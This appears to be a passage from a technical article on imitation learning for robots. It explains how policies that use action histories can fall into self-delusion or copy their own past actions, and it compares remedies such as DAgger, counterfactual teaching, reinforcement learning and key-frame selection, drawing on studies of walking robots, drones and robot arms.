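Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize. The demonstrator knows θ and always opens that box. The model has learned from many such rounds but is not told θ. Each box has the prize with probability one half, so the model predicts that the demonstrator is equally likely to open either. It acts on this prediction by picking a box at random, say box 1.

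If the model treats this choice like one of the demonstrator's, Bayes' rule gives:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the chances that the demonstrator would open box 1 when the prize is in box 1 and when it is in box 2. The model is now certain of the prize before anyone has looked inside. The same calculation would be correct for a spectator watching the demonstrator, whose choice depended on where the prize was. The model's choice did not depend on it. The model picks box 1 with probability one half wherever the prize is, so the correct calculation is:

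P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

The notation do(a = 1) marks the action as an intervention. The model set the action without access to θ, so its choice is not evidence about θ. The model can still learn from the action's effects, but it must take the action into account when interpreting them, because finding a frog in box 1 and finding one in box 2 lead to opposite conclusions.

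Ortega and colleagues also tested a model on a slot machine with five arms. The demonstrator pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. When the model treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. The model found the best arm in all three runs when it treated its pulls as interventions.

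The probabilities explain why losing did not change the model's choice. When the demonstrator pulls an arm, that arm becomes 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times as likely to be the best, relative to any other arm. A missing payout makes it 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 as likely. A model that counts its own pull as evidence, along with the missing payout, therefore doubles the odds in favour of the losing arm (6 × 1/3 = 2) after every losing pull. If it treats its pulls as interventions instead, the factor of 6 disappears and a losing pull cuts the odds to a third.

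### A short step mistaken for a sign of ice

A walking robot could make the same mistake. Suppose half of all floors are icy. A teacher that receives the floor's friction as an input takes short steps 90% of the time on ice and 10% of the time on a good floor. A student without this input learns from recordings of the teacher. On a good floor, the student happens to begin with a short step.

Suppose that a short step passes without a slip 60% of the time on ice and 90% of the time on a good floor. If the student reads its own step as the teacher's, one short step without a slip multiplies the odds of ice by:

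(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.6 / 0.9) = 6

After three such steps, the odds are 216 to 1, so the student assigns a probability of 99.5% to ice on a floor that has none. If it had counted only the absence of slips, the odds would be (2/3)³ = 8 to 27, or a probability of 23%. The false inference also makes further short steps more likely, and these seem to confirm that there is ice.

This error only slows the robot down. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a student that begins with a long step on ice would infer good grip and keep taking long steps until it slipped. The slip might correct the inference, but too late to prevent a fall.

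Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the observations clearly reveal the hidden condition. By that reasoning, a heavy load should cause less trouble than friction, because the load affects the joints at every step.

### Training on the learner's own actions

A learner can avoid the false inference if its training histories contain its own actions. In DAgger, the learner acts, and then trains to predict the action the teacher would have taken in each state the learner visited. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar scheme called counterfactual teaching. The learner's action goes into the history, but the loss depends on the probability the learner gave to the teacher's action.

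The box game shows why this works. In training rounds where the learner opened box 1 at random, the prize was in box 1 only half the time. Its first choice was therefore unrelated to the prize's location, but the contents of the opened box were related to it. A network trained to predict the teacher's choice in those rounds learns to use the contents rather than its own first choice.

Reinforcement learning has the same effect without a teacher. If the walker takes an accidental short step and then keeps taking short steps on good floors, it earns less reward than it could. Training therefore favours policies that do not treat the accident as evidence of ice.

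Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, prove a guarantee for tasks in which a hidden condition stays fixed and the history eventually reveals it. For a learner whose own states the teacher labels, the average reward per step ends up short of the expert's by at most:

gap ≤ ε · H

Here ε is the error remaining in matching the teacher after a long history, and H is an upper bound on the reward the expert loses in recovering from one mistake. Errors from the beginning of the trial do not affect this long-run average. A biped that cannot get up after a fall has a large H, so the guarantee is of little use for it. Swamy and colleagues prove a similar bound, without H, for learners trained to match the expert's reward. For a learner trained only on recordings, their bound adds up the errors from every step, and they show that some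 tasks produce a loss of this size.

In one experiment by Swamy and colleagues, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert received. The learner observed whether it was running too fast or too slowly. A learner trained on recordings earned less reward when it was given five steps of history. The same history did not cause a sharp drop for a learner trained with DAgger, and it eventually helped that learner match the expert's actions.

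More recordings do not remove self-delusion. Ortega and colleagues explain that if the demonstrator opened box 1 and the learner opens box 2, the recording does not contain what would have happened next. Another recording may begin with the demonstrator opening box 2, but it may come from a round with the prize in a different place.

Labeling the learner's own states does not always stop it from copying previous actions either. After one round of DAgger, Lee's drone completed 21.1% of 180 missions, but further rounds and changes to the inputs lowered the rate to between 11.1% and 15.6%. Even on states from the drone's own flights, changing the last command in the input still changed the output by more than 1 m/s. One possible reason is that the expert took over whenever a safety rule required it and flew between a third and half of the training flights, so many histories still contained its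 actions. The expert also knew about obstacles outside the camera's view, so the network could not infer the reason for some of the expert's labels. Lee trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### What this implies for Digit

Digit's first controller learned mainly by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for deviating from a privileged teacher. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023) report in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, a revised version of the first Digit study, that this combination helped. The network had to act to earn reward, so its training windows contained its own actions. An accidental short step was no more common on slippery floors than on others, so it could not serve as a sign of friction. Any bad habit learned from imitating the teacher would also have lowered the network's reward after the penalty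 had faded.

The controller that learned by predicting recorded walks had no such protection. Its commands are only 20 milliseconds apart, so each one is a good prediction of the next. Copying the previous command cannot have been a severe problem, though, because Digit walked around San Francisco with this controller for a week. Self-delusion was also unlikely, because the recorded actions came from the first controller, which had almost no information that the new network lacked, and the floor never varied.

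The risk would be greater if engineers recorded a privileged teacher on many floors and trained a network only to predict those recordings. For the trail controller, Radosavovic and colleagues followed prediction with reinforcement learning on uneven terrain. This stage should have corrected false inferences from the first, because the network practised with its own actions in its window. The Digit studies did not test for either failure, so both the greater risk and the correction are inferences. Replacing the last action in Digit's window, as Lee did with the drone's last command, would show how strongly each controller copies.

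### More demonstrations or fewer frames

Studies of robot arms from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much harm a long history does. The policies in these studies learn from people operating the robot, and a long enough history contains most of what the operators remember. Self-delusion is therefore less of a concern than copying past actions and other habits that work only on recorded demonstrations.

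In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on four real-world tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Policies with a long history succeeded in 12.8% of trials on average, compared with 14.4% for policies that received only the current observation. One history-based policy sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when its gripper was empty.

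Mark and colleagues attribute such failures to poor coverage of possible histories in the training data. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a robot that makes one mistake soon has a history unlike any recording. In simulation, they tried to help a policy enter a seven-digit code by also training it to output how many buttons it had pressed. Its count became more accurate on recordings, but on the robot's own runs, count accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

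BPP (Big Picture Policies) shortens the history instead. A vision-language model picks out a few key frames, such as the moment when a drawer opens, and the policy receives these along with the current observation, so two searches with different fumbles produce nearly the same input. Its average success rate on the four real tasks was 53.6%, compared with 31.8% for the best earlier method. However, the vision-language model takes 3 to 5 seconds to respond, which is too slow for a walking robot that has only a fraction of a second to react to a slip.

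*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* reports that plain history does much less harm with enough demonstrations and a suitable network. In one simulated task, an arm pushes a block to the centre of a table and then back to where it started. Long-context policies did worse than short-context ones with 24 demonstrations, even though the task requires memory, but better with 48 or 96. The long-context policies that failed usually mishandled the block. Those that pushed it back mostly chose the correct side, so they had learned to use their memory before they learned to push well.

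Mark and colleagues found something similar when they varied the number of demonstrations for a mug-swapping task. The plain-history policy did worse at first as they added data, but eventually matched BPP.

The choice of network may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Mark and colleagues used a diffusion Transformer, a type of network that often failed in the long-context study where another design worked. The long-context study also had a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task with plain history and 100 demonstrations, whereas plain history reached only 25% in the BPP experiments. The robots and set-ups differed, so this comparison is inconclusive.

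When demonstrations were scarce, a policy trained on a mixture of short and long histories performed as well as the best short-context policy. The study trained only one policy per setting and reported the best of several saved versions, so small differences between settings are unreliable.

### Adapting from a demonstrator's actions

Past actions can also be good evidence about a new condition if they come from someone who has adapted to it. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, use such actions to prepare an arm for an unfamiliar low-level controller. The same command moves the arm differently under a stiff PD controller and a soft one, and the best strategy may differ too. An operator using a soft controller inserts a USB plug by pressing it against the port and feeling for the opening. With a stiff controller, the plug would jam,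 so the operator aligns it first.

Their policy receives three demonstrations recorded with the controller the arm will use. Across six types of controller, each left out of training in turn, this raised the average success rate from 17.5% to 50.3%. The policy also received a description of the controller and was trained on extra data with recalculated commands, but these explain little of the gain. The extra data alone gave a success rate of 15.0%, and adding the description to a policy with the demonstrations raised success by only about three percentage points.

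The demonstrations also helped more than a model of how the arm responds to commands. On new combinations of task and controller, a policy with such a model succeeded in 27% of trials, while a policy with demonstrations from a different task succeeded in 50%. Recordings of the arm moving freely were less useful than recordings that included contact.

This method avoids self-delusion because the operator had experience with the controller when choosing the recorded actions, so the policy can correctly treat them as evidence. A separate network encodes the demonstrations once, before the trial begins, and the policy's own actions never enter that context. The policy adapts in context from these demonstrations rather than from the robot's own experience. Someone has to demonstrate a task under the new condition first, which is feasible for a new controller but not for an oil patch the robot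 meets in the middle of a walk.

### When history helps an imitator

History helps when the task depends on something missing from the current observation. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, adding a second observation increased the reward on five of six tasks, probably because speed can be estimated from two joint positions. In the long-context study, an arm had to carry a brick to the centre of a table and then return it. With a short history, the controller could not distinguish the two parts of the task, and the arm jittered between them however many demonstrations the controller had trained on.

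If the current observation is nearly enough to choose an action, as it was for the kitchen robots, a longer history helps an imitator little and gives it more chances to learn a misleading shortcut. The risk is greatest when demonstrations are few, actions change slowly, or the demonstrator had information that never appears in the history.

Walking controllers trained by reinforcement learning face less of this risk because they train on the consequences of their own actions. Mark and colleagues note that these controllers routinely use memory, while the most successful imitation policies for robot arms mostly rely on the current observation or a very short history.
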